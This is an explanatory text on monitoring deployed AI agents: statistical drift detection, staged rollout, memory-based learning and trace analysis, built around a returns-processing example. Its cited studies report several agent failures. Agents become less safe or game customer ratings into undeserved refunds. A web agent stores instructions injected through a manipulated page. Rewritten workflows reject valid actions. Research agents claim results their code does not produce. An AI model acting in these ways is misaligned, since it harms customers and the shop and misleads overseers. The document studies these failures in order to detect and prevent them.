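None of these counts measures whether the code was correct. Fewer reads could mean carelessness, or simpler tasks in files the agent had already read. The user's interruptions also rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. That is closer to a measure of quality, but it still depends on the work and the user's patience. Rerunning a set of saved tasks under the old and new settings would have given much stronger evidence than millions more log entries.

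### How small a change the weekly sample can reveal

A control chart plots the same measure every week, with limits that normal variation will rarely cross. The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the long-run average. If the shop reviews 400 random runs a week and the normal defect rate is 7%, the standard error is √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 400), or 1.28 percentage points, and the limits are about 3.2% and 10.8%. A week with 44 or more defective runs, or with 12 or fewer, is outside the limits.

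This chart gives a false alarm only about once every seven or eight years, but in a given week it usually misses a rise in the defect rate to 10%. The sample would then contain 40 defective runs on average, and the chance of reaching the 44 that trigger an alarm is only about 28%. The shop would wait an average of three and a half weeks for an alarm, with 300 extra defective runs each week. Combining the human labels with the grader's verdicts, as PPI++ does, would lower the upper limit to about 10% and raise the weekly chance of catching the rise to about half.

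To compare two periods directly, the shop can calculate how many labelled runs it needs from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two defect rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real change from p₁ to p₂ four times in five. For defect rates of 7% and 10%, n is about 1,350 runs on each side. At five minutes per run, people would need 225 hours to label both sets. A test with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a 3% drop like Anthropic's, such as a fall in an agent's success rate from 93% to 90%.

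A single conversation provides far less evidence. Şenol applied similar reasoning to a monitor that averages an agent's last 20 answers. If the agent is normally right 80% of the time, then from one conversation the monitor can reliably detect only a drop of at least 24 percentage points. If it pools 18 conversations, it can detect a drop of 5 points.

### Adding up small signs

A control chart judges each week separately, so three slightly bad weeks don't count for more than one. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess. With xₜ defective runs in week t, the running total is

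Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 34).

The 34 is halfway between the 28 defective runs expected at a 7% rate and the 40 expected at 10%. In a normal week the total falls, but never below zero. Suppose the shop sets the alarm to go off when the total exceeds 10, and then finds 38, 39 and 37 defective runs in successive weeks. The total rises to 4, then 9, then 12, so the alarm goes off in the third week, although no week came near 44.

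This chart takes about two and a half weeks on average to detect a rise to 10%, compared with three and a half on the control chart. For a rise to 9%, it takes about five weeks instead of ten. False alarms are about as rare on both charts.

### Looking at the data every day

Many teams repeat an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. Li tried this on streams of regraded old items, testing the most recent items each time a new score arrived. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one data set and 67% from the other, although no grader had changed.

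Li's own method stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results. It works like a bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in the defect rate from 7% to 10% and starts with an imaginary $1. Each defective run multiplies the stake by 0.10 ÷ 0.07, or 1.43, and each sound run multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.93, or 0.97. If the true rate is still 7%, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 10%, the stake reaches $20 after about 490 reviewed runs on average, little more than a week's work.

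The test assumes that 7% was the normal rate. It also works best when the shop knows when a change might have begun. After ten weeks without a change, the stake would typically have shrunk to less than a billionth of a dollar and would take far too long to recover. The shop should therefore start a new bet at each release, although each new bet adds another chance of a false alarm. It should use the CUSUM chart for changes that could begin on any day.

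In Li's experiments, this kind of test raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. Li also tuned Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, on separate data. It had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3% on the two data sets, but detected the switch to the newer grader in only 8% and 40% of runs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines continuous testing with a few human labels and a model's verdicts on the rest. This combination shortened the time to an alarm, though the paper's language-model test used only one small model and a simulated shift to harder questions.

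### Watching many measures at once

If the shop tests 20 unrelated measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of measures, so each is tested at 0.25%. This makes each test less sensitive, so the shop would need about 2,570 labelled runs in each sample, instead of 1,350, to tell 7% from 10% with the same power.

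Watching only the overall rate, however, can miss a problem confined to one group. Li made quality fall in a single topic and found that a monitor of the overall average never detected it, while one that watched each topic separately often did. The shop could miss the misread dates in the same way, since they affect only about a third of returns. It makes sense to set separate alarms for a few groups chosen in advance, such as returns with ambiguous dates and unusually long conversations, and to keep the remaining measures for investigating an alarm.

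An alarm also does not have to stop the agent. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes two levels of response. If a measure is moderately above its limit, a person reviews some runs while the agent continues. If it is more than one and a half times the limit, or stays high for too long, the agent goes out of service. When an alarm is false, the shop wastes far less work by reading 20 extra runs than by sending 10,000 returns to staff.

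### Gradual rollout and rollback

Comparing this week with last week can mislead because so much else changes. When the shop releases a new prompt, it can avoid this problem by randomly assigning 10% of customers to the new version and leaving the rest on the old one. Both groups then include the same mix of January presents and difficult customers, and the same grader judges both, so a difference too large for chance must come from the new version.

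A small rollout works well for detecting large failures. If the new prompt raised the defect rate from 7% to 20%, about 105 labelled runs from each group would probably be enough to show it. Detecting a rise to 10% would require about 1,350 from each, which would take nearly seven weeks if the shop split its 400 weekly reviews equally. The shop has to choose between waiting, paying for more reviews and accepting that it may miss small declines in quality.

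The comparison reveals only problems that differ between the groups. If the provider replaces the model that both versions use, both may get worse together, and the comparison would miss it. Problems that occur only in rare conditions are also easy to miss unless those conditions are compared separately. In a rollout of the Claude Code caching change, most sessions would have looked normal, but comparing only sessions resumed after an hour would have been much more likely to reveal the bug.

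The shop should decide before the release what would make it go back to the old version. For example, it could stop the rollout at once after one confirmed disclosure of another customer's data, and restore the old version the same day if there is a significant rise in wrongful refusals. Without such a rule, the people who built the new version will find it easy to argue for another week of data. Going back requires a saved copy of the old prompt, tool definitions and settings. It may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, and it won't recover refunds already paid.

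Releasing one change at a time makes the cause of a drop in quality easier to identify. Claude Code's first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks, so users affected by both could not have distinguished them by symptoms alone.

### Published measures of agent drift

Human labels are expensive, so several researchers have proposed detecting drift by monitoring an agent's behaviour instead. But the changed behaviour may be just as good. *DriftGuard* (2026) separates action drift, such as a different tool or argument, from outcome drift, which affects security or task completion, and notes that action drift doesn't prove outcome drift.

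*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) and *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) propose broad sets of measures, while Narayanan and Nagaraj focus on the agent's written reasoning. The table also includes two approaches from earlier in this section.

| Work | What it watches | Where it was tested | Did a change in behaviour imply worse decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rath | Twelve measures of outputs, tool use, coordination and errors | 847 simulated workflows | Only inside the simulation |
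| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Average meaning of the agent's written reasoning | Artificial data; no model ran | Not tested |
| Pandey | Variety of outputs, incomplete tool results, confidence and explanations | Artificial traces, with anecdotes from live systems | Not shown |
| Şenol | Consistency, coherence and stability of answers | Real models on artificial tasks | No; stability rose as accuracy fell |
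| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Probabilities of a single output token | 189 live endpoints | Not tested |

Rath's Agent Stability Index is a weighted average in which 1 means perfect stability. It signals drift after three consecutive windows below 0.75. In a simulation, drifting systems completed 51% of tasks and stable ones 87%, but these figures are projections and can't show how real agents behave. The average can also hide serious problems. Human intervention is one of three measures in a group with a total weight of 0.20. If people had to correct the agent so often that this measure fell to zero, while every other measure stayed at 1, the index would still be 0.93.

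Narayanan and Nagaraj turn an agent's reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and compare the average for recent runs with the average for approved runs. In their simulation, the method flagged all seven agents with planted drift and none of the other ten, but the planted drift was more than three times the alarm limit. The method would probably miss the coat refund, because "bought 3 April, 17 days ago, eligible" reads just like the reasoning in a correct run.

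For the most closely monitored agents, the monitor compared the latest 100 runs with 500 approved runs. Setting the limit for flagging a change by splitting the 500 into two halves of 250 underestimates how much an average of only 100 runs varies. In their simulation, this mistake caused the monitor to flag about 90% of agents that hadn't changed. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 to set the limit solved the problem.

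Pandey's accounts of live systems are plausible. In one, a customer-profile service timed out and returned old or incomplete data in the correct format. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. The experiments, however, used artificial data in which Pandey held accuracy almost constant while the outputs became less varied. They show that monitoring accuracy can miss a loss of variety, but not that a loss of variety predicts bad decisions. Entropy, one of the proposed early-warning measures, didn't track the loss consistently. It was 0.965 in the first healthy week, with 20 categories of output, and 0.973 in the fourth week, when only 8 remained.

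*Nautilus Compass* (2026) computes a drift score for coding agents by comparing each user prompt with a set of reference texts. Since the score is based on the user's prompt, it can't show on its own whether the agent made a worse decision.

Şenol's results show most clearly the risk of relying on such measures. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which a stability dashboard would have shown as an improvement. The model was reasoning from a wrong version of the records in much the same way each time.

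Behavioural measures are still useful for deciding which runs people should read. If the share of incomplete order lookups doubles, the shop can label a sample of those runs the same day to find out whether the decisions were wrong.

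## Measuring whether an agent learns in service

Some agents learn from their own runs, so their quality can change even when nobody changes the model, the tools or the settings. Suppose the shop gives its returns agent a memory. After each run, the agent writes a note about what it learned, which it can look up when a similar return comes in. The shop then needs to know whether the notes improve the agent's decisions, worsen them or have no effect.

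### What can change with experience

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, describes learning with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness keeps between runs, e is new experience (records of runs and any feedback on them), and U is the procedure that turns experience into an update. Retraining a large model is expensive and can damage its other abilities, so many learning agents change only s. For the returns agent, s might include a note that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, a saved procedure for returns without a receipt, and a prompt that another model rewrites after failures.

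Other improvements can look like learning on a dashboard. The provider may release a better model, which changes θ for reasons unrelated to the shop's experience. Customers may learn to give the order number in their first message, which makes the agent's job easier. If the shop mistakes either for learning, it may keep paying for a memory that doesn't help the agent.

### Gain, transfer and cost

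The obvious measure is a learning curve, which plots the success rate against the amount of experience. It works only if the tasks stay equally difficult. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start:

gain = score with memory − score without memory

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for the agent affects its scores both with and without memory, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Dividing the average gain by the room for improvement (the maximum score minus the score without memory) allows comparison between different kinds of task. If the maximum is 100%, an agent that goes from 94% to 96% has gained a third of what was available. Testing whether the agent can recall a stored fact is no substitute for measuring this gain, although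 many benchmarks test little else, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).

Experience can improve an agent's performance on one kind of task and worsen it on another. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defines two measures of these effects. Suppose an agent learns from T kinds of task in turn. Let R(i, j) be its success rate on kind j after it has learned from kinds 1 to i, and let b(j) be its success rate on kind j before any learning.

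Forward transfer = [1 ÷ (T − 1)] × sum over i = 2 to T of [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)]

Backward transfer = [1 ÷ (T − 1)] × sum over i = 1 to T − 1 of [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

Forward transfer measures how much earlier experience helps with a kind of task that is still new to the agent. Backward transfer measures how later experience affects the kinds of task it has already learned, and a large negative value means forgetting. The table gives invented success rates for the shop.

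| The agent has learned from | Clothing | Electronics | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Clothing | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| Clothing, electronics | 86% | 85% | 66% |
| Clothing, electronics, furniture | 82% | 83% | 80% |

Forward transfer is [(74 − 70) + (66 − 60)] ÷ 2, or +5 points. Backward transfer is [(82 − 90) + (83 − 85)] ÷ 2, or −5 points. The average over all three columns rises at every step, from 70% to about 82%, so it does not show that clothing has lost eight of the ten points it gained.

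Papers also use these names for different formulas. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only gains as backward transfer and reports losses separately as forgetting. If an agent scores 80% on a task after learning it, then 90% and 70% in two later tests, the net change averages zero, but the paper's formulas give 5 points each for backward transfer and forgetting. A positive backward transfer in its results therefore doesn't mean that the agent kept what it knew.

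Cost per success is the total cost of the runs, including writing and searching the memory, divided by the number of successes. If memory raises the shop's success rate from 93% to 95% and the cost of a run from 20 to 26 cents, the cost per success rises from about 22 to 27 cents. The extra spending is still worthwhile if a typical error costs $180, because the shop pays $600 more a week for 200 more successes, or $3 each.

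### When easier cases look like learning

Suppose the agent gets 97% of simple returns right and 87% of difficult ones. In January 60% of returns are simple, so its overall success rate is 93%. By June 90% are simple, and the rate is 96%. The agent is no better at either kind of return, but the rise looks like learning because its memory has filled with thousands of notes in the meantime.

The shop can detect this by sending a random 10% of returns to the same agent with its memory switched off, including any saved procedures and rewritten prompts. In June this group also succeeds 96% of the time, so the gain is zero. The agent also scores 92% in both months on a fixed task set with equal numbers of simple and difficult returns, which again shows no gain.

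Together the two checks can separate most explanations for a rise:

| Cause of the rise | Live returns, memory on | Live returns, memory off | Fixed tasks, memory on | Fixed tasks, memory off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases, or customers who ask better | Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Better model from the provider | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Learning from experience | Rises | Steady | Rises | Steady |

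Fixed tasks can also reveal learning that a run of harder cases would hide. The agent must never write to its memory during these tasks, or it will learn the test. Yang and colleagues follow this rule with the tasks they repeat.

The shop would have to label about 1,860 runs in each group for the live comparison to distinguish 94% from 96% four times in five. At five minutes a run, that is 155 hours of reading per group. Running the fixed tasks with and without memory usually takes less work because the same tasks are used in both conditions, but it covers only the cases in the set.

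### Experiments that measured gains

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a customer-service agent on 97 simulated banking tasks, four times each. The model's weights never changed, and every version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. One version had no memory. Another was told after each run only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

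| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while the version without memory stayed flat. Memory also transferred between models, and Mistral reached 28.9% using Claude's notes, well above its result with its own.

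With Mistral, all three versions solved 3.1% of tasks in all four attempts, a measure called pass^4. A task does not count as solved on this measure if the agent fails once, learns from the correction and then succeeds three times, so tracking learning requires plotting the success rate at each attempt.

These results show that the agent learned to handle recurring cases, but not that it learned anything useful for new ones. During the first round, the memory filled with lessons from other tasks, yet first attempts succeeded only slightly more often than without memory (9 successes against 6 for Mistral, 26 against 22 for Claude), a difference that could easily be chance. Other limitations are that the feedback was always correct, each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Many of the shop's returns resemble earlier ones, so learning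 to handle recurring cases could still be valuable.

Other tests found smaller or less reliable gains. Across the six domains that Asawa and colleagues tested, the best system kept the whole history in the prompt and achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. A system that used a different model and maintained a "playbook" of lessons achieved 8.6% at about twice the cost. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 48.2% of a set of general questions without memory, 52.2% with the paper's own method, and less than 48.2% with every competing memory method.

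Yang and colleagues compared eight memory systems that all used the same model. Four did worse than no memory on coding tasks, whichever mix of helpful and unhelpful experience came first. Three others did worse than no memory on tool use, including AutoSkill, which saves reusable procedures and was the best of the eight on coding. In *LifeMem* (2026), AutoSkill had a backward transfer of −29 points on tasks in simulated physical environments. A good result on someone else's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a memory system will help with returns.

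Some reported gains can't be attributed to learning alone. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the best of 17 systems passed 47.7% of the levels, and feedback followed by a second attempt raised the median system's result by 5.3 points. Part of that rise may come from the second attempt itself, because an agent that tries again will sometimes succeed by luck.

### When experience makes an agent worse

Many agents regularly rewrite their notes into general lessons to keep the memory short. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) found that this often improves performance at first and then harms it. The test used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle and could see the correct solutions while doing so. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles.

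That drop is somewhat exaggerated, because the puzzles chosen were ones the model had just solved, so its starting accuracy was 100%. In a fairer repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Newer models that managed their own memory also declined after an early peak:

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
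|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

A shop that tested its agent's memory for only a month might see the peak and miss the later decline, which seems to be caused mainly by rewriting the lessons. When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it kept solving every puzzle. Lessons updated step by step tend to lose the conditions under which they apply, so "refund without a receipt if the order is in the system" could become "refund without a receipt".

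Rewritten procedures can also become too strict. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a model revise a service agent's workflow after failures on difficult tasks. The model kept adding checks until the workflow rejected valid actions. When the model had to preserve the core of the original workflow, the agent scored 57% on simple retail tasks, compared with 43% when rewriting was unrestricted. The comparison doesn't show how far either score fell from its starting point.

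Harmless experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models collect experience from ordinary tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. All seven carried out more of these requests than before on all three benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Giving GPT-4o extra instructions of the same length instead of experience resulted in a rate of 38%, so longer prompts don't explain the rise.

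The researchers think this happens because the notes describe how to finish tasks but rarely cover when to refuse. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests. Similarly, a memory built from thousands of successful refunds might make the returns agent more likely to pay.

### Why customer ratings mislead

Customers mostly rate whether they got what they wanted, and they often don't know what the policy entitles them to. Suppose 80 of 100 customers are entitled to a refund, and 90% of customers who receive one give a high rating, compared with 30% of those refused. An agent that decides every case correctly gets 72 + 6 = 78 high ratings, while an agent that refunds everyone gets 90 but gives 20 undeserved refunds.

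In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

This was a small simulation with an older model. In a broader test, the researchers gave seven models 40 invented histories from sales, service, medicine and finance in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. The models followed the shortcut or otherwise acted against someone's interests in about 72% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Telling the models to treat memories as references and not rules reduced the rate only to 51%. The histories invited the mistake, so the rates are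 weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary service, but using a stronger model clearly doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that biased user feedback made agents with memory less safe.

Ratings are still useful for judging tone and choosing runs to review. But the agent should rely only on a reviewer or a check against the specification to learn that a refund was right. Tablan and colleagues' agent learned from a check of the final database state, not from how pleased the simulated customer was.

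### Controls on what the agent learns

Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing each memory with its source, its authority label, who wrote it and the result of any check on it. They cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden there and later recalled them on other websites.

Recording each note's source also helps the shop withdraw outdated notes. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 45 days, for example, it has to find every note that relies on the old limit. In another cited study, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory once facts had changed, while withdrawing contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

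**Operators should test updates before they take effect.** Pan and colleagues treat each lasting change an agent makes to itself as a versioned repair that the operator has to retest and monitor. The shop could hold back new notes and, once a week, run its regression set with the current memory and with the proposed one. The set should include cases the new notes are meant to improve, old kinds of return, and requests the agent ought to refuse.

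Tablan and colleagues also let the agent save a lesson only after the run had ended. If the agent had failed and received no correction, it could record only what to avoid. Such a rule prevents an agent from storing a confident guess as fact.

**The original runs are worth keeping.** In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests, agents that could keep raw examples were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. If a lesson proves wrong, the shop can also write a new one from the original runs instead of patching the old wording.

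**Operators should keep versions of an agent's memory so they can undo changes.** *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a memory that adds every change to a permanent log and saves numbered snapshots, so an operator can return the agent to an earlier state without replaying the whole log. Few systems can do this, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback to be the rarest of the capabilities it found.

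Suppose the shop discovers that on 3 June its agent saved the note "refunding late returns earns five stars". The agent may have merged that note into others, so deleting it isn't enough. The shop can restore the snapshot from 2 June, then retest the later notes and add back the sound ones. To find refunds the bad note has already caused, the shop needs each trace to show which notes the agent read.

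## Analysing behaviour and tracing failures

Graders, control charts and regression sets find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for. Suppose the returns agent starts asking for a photograph of the item even when a customer is returning it because it doesn't fit. Some customers give up rather than take one. The agent hasn't paid an undeserved refund or refused anyone, so these runs meet the shop's specification, and the customers who give up seldom complain. To find a problem like this, someone has to study many runs together without a fixed list of faults.

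### From a pile of traces to a new check

Jarmak recommends starting with the twenty most recent failed runs, reading each from beginning to end and noting the first failure that materially changed its course. The batch should include runs that seem to have succeeded but skipped a check, since nobody knows whether they did succeed. Reading these twenty runs also shows whether the traces hold enough detail to explain a failure. The reviewer then widens the set to about a hundred runs, covering different tasks, outcomes, versions and tools, and sorts the notes into five to ten classes.

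With 10,000 runs a week, software has to do the first sorting. A model writes a short summary of each run, and the shop groups similar summaries. One group might contain 300 runs in which the customer stopped replying. A common way to form the groups is to turn each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and put nearby vectors together. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a model instead read shuffled batches of summaries and listed the behaviours that recurred in each batch, and a final pass merged the lists into 15 patterns.

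People then read the full traces of a random sample from each group, because a summary can leave out the detail that matters. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that many failures of research agents leave no sign in the final report. For example, an agent may claim a result that its code doesn't produce, and a reader can discover this only by comparing the report with the code and logs. Good software helps with the reading. In a small test reported in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a trace with a new viewer, compared with 145 seconds with a standard one.

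If reviewers find that the agent asked for a photograph in 14 of 20 abandoned returns, they name the pattern and define it narrowly enough to count how often it occurs, for example as "asks for a photograph even though the customer gave a reason other than damage".

A search through many possible patterns is likely to turn up some by chance, so the shop should count this one again in the following week's runs. Suppose that week has 9,000 returns for reasons other than damage. The agent asked for a photograph in 900 of them, and 270 of those customers (30%) gave up, compared with 405 of the other 8,100 (5%). If the request for a photograph explains the whole difference, about 225 customers a week give up because of it.

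The photograph requests may not be why customers give up, though. *Gym-Anything* found that agents abandoned a program's main interface for another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, but an agent may switch tools because the run is already going badly. Similarly, the returns agent may ask for photographs mainly in awkward cases. The shop can test this by telling the agent not to ask in a random half of runs. If fewer of those customers give up, the shop can add a new task to the regression set and a line of code that flags needless photograph requests.

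Groups of failures are most useful when every failure in a group needs the same repair. Two runs may both time out, one because the courier's server was slow and the other because the agent kept repeating a lookup. *Self-Harness* (2026) therefore records why the final check failed, which agent behaviour was connected with the failure, and whether that behaviour caused it. It then groups failures that one change to the harness could plausibly fix.

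Grouping by similar wording would also miss the misread dates, because the summaries of those runs look normal. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing sets of runs that differ in one controlled respect, such as the version of the prompt. Even if the shop didn't suspect the date format, comparing returns from before and after it changed on 14 April would show that refusals jumped for purchases made in the first twelve days of a month and stayed level for all others.

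### How well these systems work

Manglik and colleagues built a system in which some agents, called scouts, read a small sample of traces and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one proposed pattern against every trace and label the pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report states how common each confirmed pattern is and lists the traces that show it.

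On a set of very hard exam questions, an agent gave 112 wrong answers after using Python. In 94 of these cases, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematics. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never caught the mistake, because it tested only whether the calculation was consistent with the same wrong approach.

In the system's main test, experts read its reports and then modified an agent's harness, which raised the agent's success rate by 30.4 percentage points. With reports from the strongest competing system, the gain was 16.2 points. These gains are better evidence than a high score for report quality, because a well-written report can still be useless. However, the researchers tested their own system on benchmark tasks with known answers. The shop doesn't know the right answer for most of its runs, so it would have to compare runs that reviewers had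 labelled.

OpenAI has applied a similar idea to real conversations with ChatGPT. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes models that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the problems they find. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked ambiguously for a spreadsheet macro, and the code deleted entire rows of data. Sheahan checked the method by showing that it reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For the shop, this method would probably find the needless photographs but not the undeserved refunds, because those upset no customer.

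Automatically generated lists of failure types are fairly complete. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compared a machine-made list with lists that experts made from about 500 runs on each of three benchmarks. The machine-made list covered at least 70% of the experts' failure types on every benchmark, and 91% on the best one. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tested whether its written descriptions of failures were precise enough for a classifier to sort 1,244 failures into the right groups. The classifier agreed with the original grouping 88.5% of the time, excluding failures it left unassigned.

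The same study suggests that one agent's list is a poor guide to another's failures. Four of nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or harness shared at least one kind of failure, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs. The searches weren't designed as matched comparisons, so some of the gap may come from how thoroughly the researchers tested each agent. Still, the shop should look for new patterns after a change of model instead of relying on last year's list. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on a system for cheaply grouping millions of steps, similarly warns that old categories can distort the view of new runs.

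### Deciding what to fix first

A search like this may turn up more problems than the shop can investigate. Many industries rank problems with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace engineers and makers of medical devices use. In its classic form, analysts score each kind of failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. The shop's list might look like this:

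| Pattern | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refunds after misread dates | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 |
| Needless requests for photographs | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Clumsy wording | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

Including detection makes sense because a failure that nobody notices can continue for months. But the product ranks disclosing customers' data below needless photographs, an order few shops would accept. It is safer to send every high-severity problem straight to a person and use the product only to rank the rest.

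*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to sort an agent system's alarms automatically. The paper proposes ranking failures by severity, probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Its experiment used only severity, rated on a four-level scale from a US military standard.

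The system under test read financial documents for an audit. The researchers invented 120 manufacturing companies with ten documents each. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second copy of the documents with one planted error, such as a wrong total, which gave 220 runs in all. The system was at an early stage and had two known defects. It treated every document as an invoice, and the part meant to compare each document with others never received the others.

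Automatic checks on the system's logs produced 10,453 findings. The sorting rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. Of the 243, 220 came from a mistake in the test setup, where hidden files created by Apple computers had doubled the expected number of documents. Only the other 23 might have needed human review. The checks also did not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones.

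The experiment doesn't show that the sorting was right, because the researchers had fixed a suggested severity for each check in advance. One check produced 10,057 of the marginal findings, all from the defect that made the system treat every document as an invoice. According to the paper, that defect hid the planted errors, so it was among the most important to repair. But the findings from it were judged one by one and sent to automatic tracking, where no person would review them.

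The shop can avoid this by grouping findings by cause before ranking them. One mistaken refund is a medium-severity violation, but a hundred a week with the same cause are a single, expensive problem.

### From the refund back to the first wrong step

When a problem is worth investigating, a reviewer has to find where it began. In the coat case, they work backwards from the symptom, a $180 refund that the customer wasn't entitled to.

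| Step | What happened | Was it right, given what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asked to return the coat | Not the agent's step |
| 2 | The agent verified the customer's identity | Yes |
| 3 | The order lookup returned 04/03/2026 | Yes, though the format is ambiguous |
| 4 | The agent read 3 April and counted 17 days | No |
| 5 | The refund tool paid $180 | Yes, if the count had been right |
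| 6 | The agent confirmed the refund | Yes, if the count had been right |

In some runs, the first wrong step is hard to see because its consequences look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). In one example, a browsing agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also go wrong. A reader who looks for the most obvious trouble will pick one of those attempts instead of step 12.

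The table gives the reviewer a hypothesis, and replaying the run can test it. The reviewer restores the run as it stood after step 3, in a test copy that can't pay anyone, and lets the agent continue many times. Each set of replays changes one thing at most. Suppose the customer had also written that the refund was urgent, and 20 replays of each version gave these results:

| Change | Replays that ended in a refund |
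|---|---|
| None | 17 of 20 |
| The date reads "4 March 2026" | 0 of 20 |
| The prompt says that the shop writes the day first | 1 of 20 |
| The customer doesn't mention urgency | 16 of 20 |

The unchanged replays are easy to forget, but the others mean little without them. They show that the agent usually misreads this date, so the original refund was not a chance error. If only one unchanged replay in 20 had ended in a refund, 0 in 20 with the clearer date would not show that the change helped. The customer's urgency made no visible difference. Even the clearest result, 0 refunds in 20, is compatible with a true refund rate of up to about 14%.

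Replays can also locate the failing step, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step after which every possible continuation ends in failure. The coat run could still have ended well after step 3, as it did in three of the unchanged replays. If the agent paid in all 20 replays that started after step 4, step 4 would be the failing step. In practice the shop has to settle for "almost every continuation", because an agent might always correct its mistake at the last moment.

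### The step that failed and the party responsible

Suppose the shop also has a second model that checks every refund against the order record before payment, and it approved the refund for the coat. By the definition that many benchmarks use, the failure still lies with the agent that misread the date, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker approved the refund, and catching such errors was its job. Both answers are useful, since the shop would want to repair both components.

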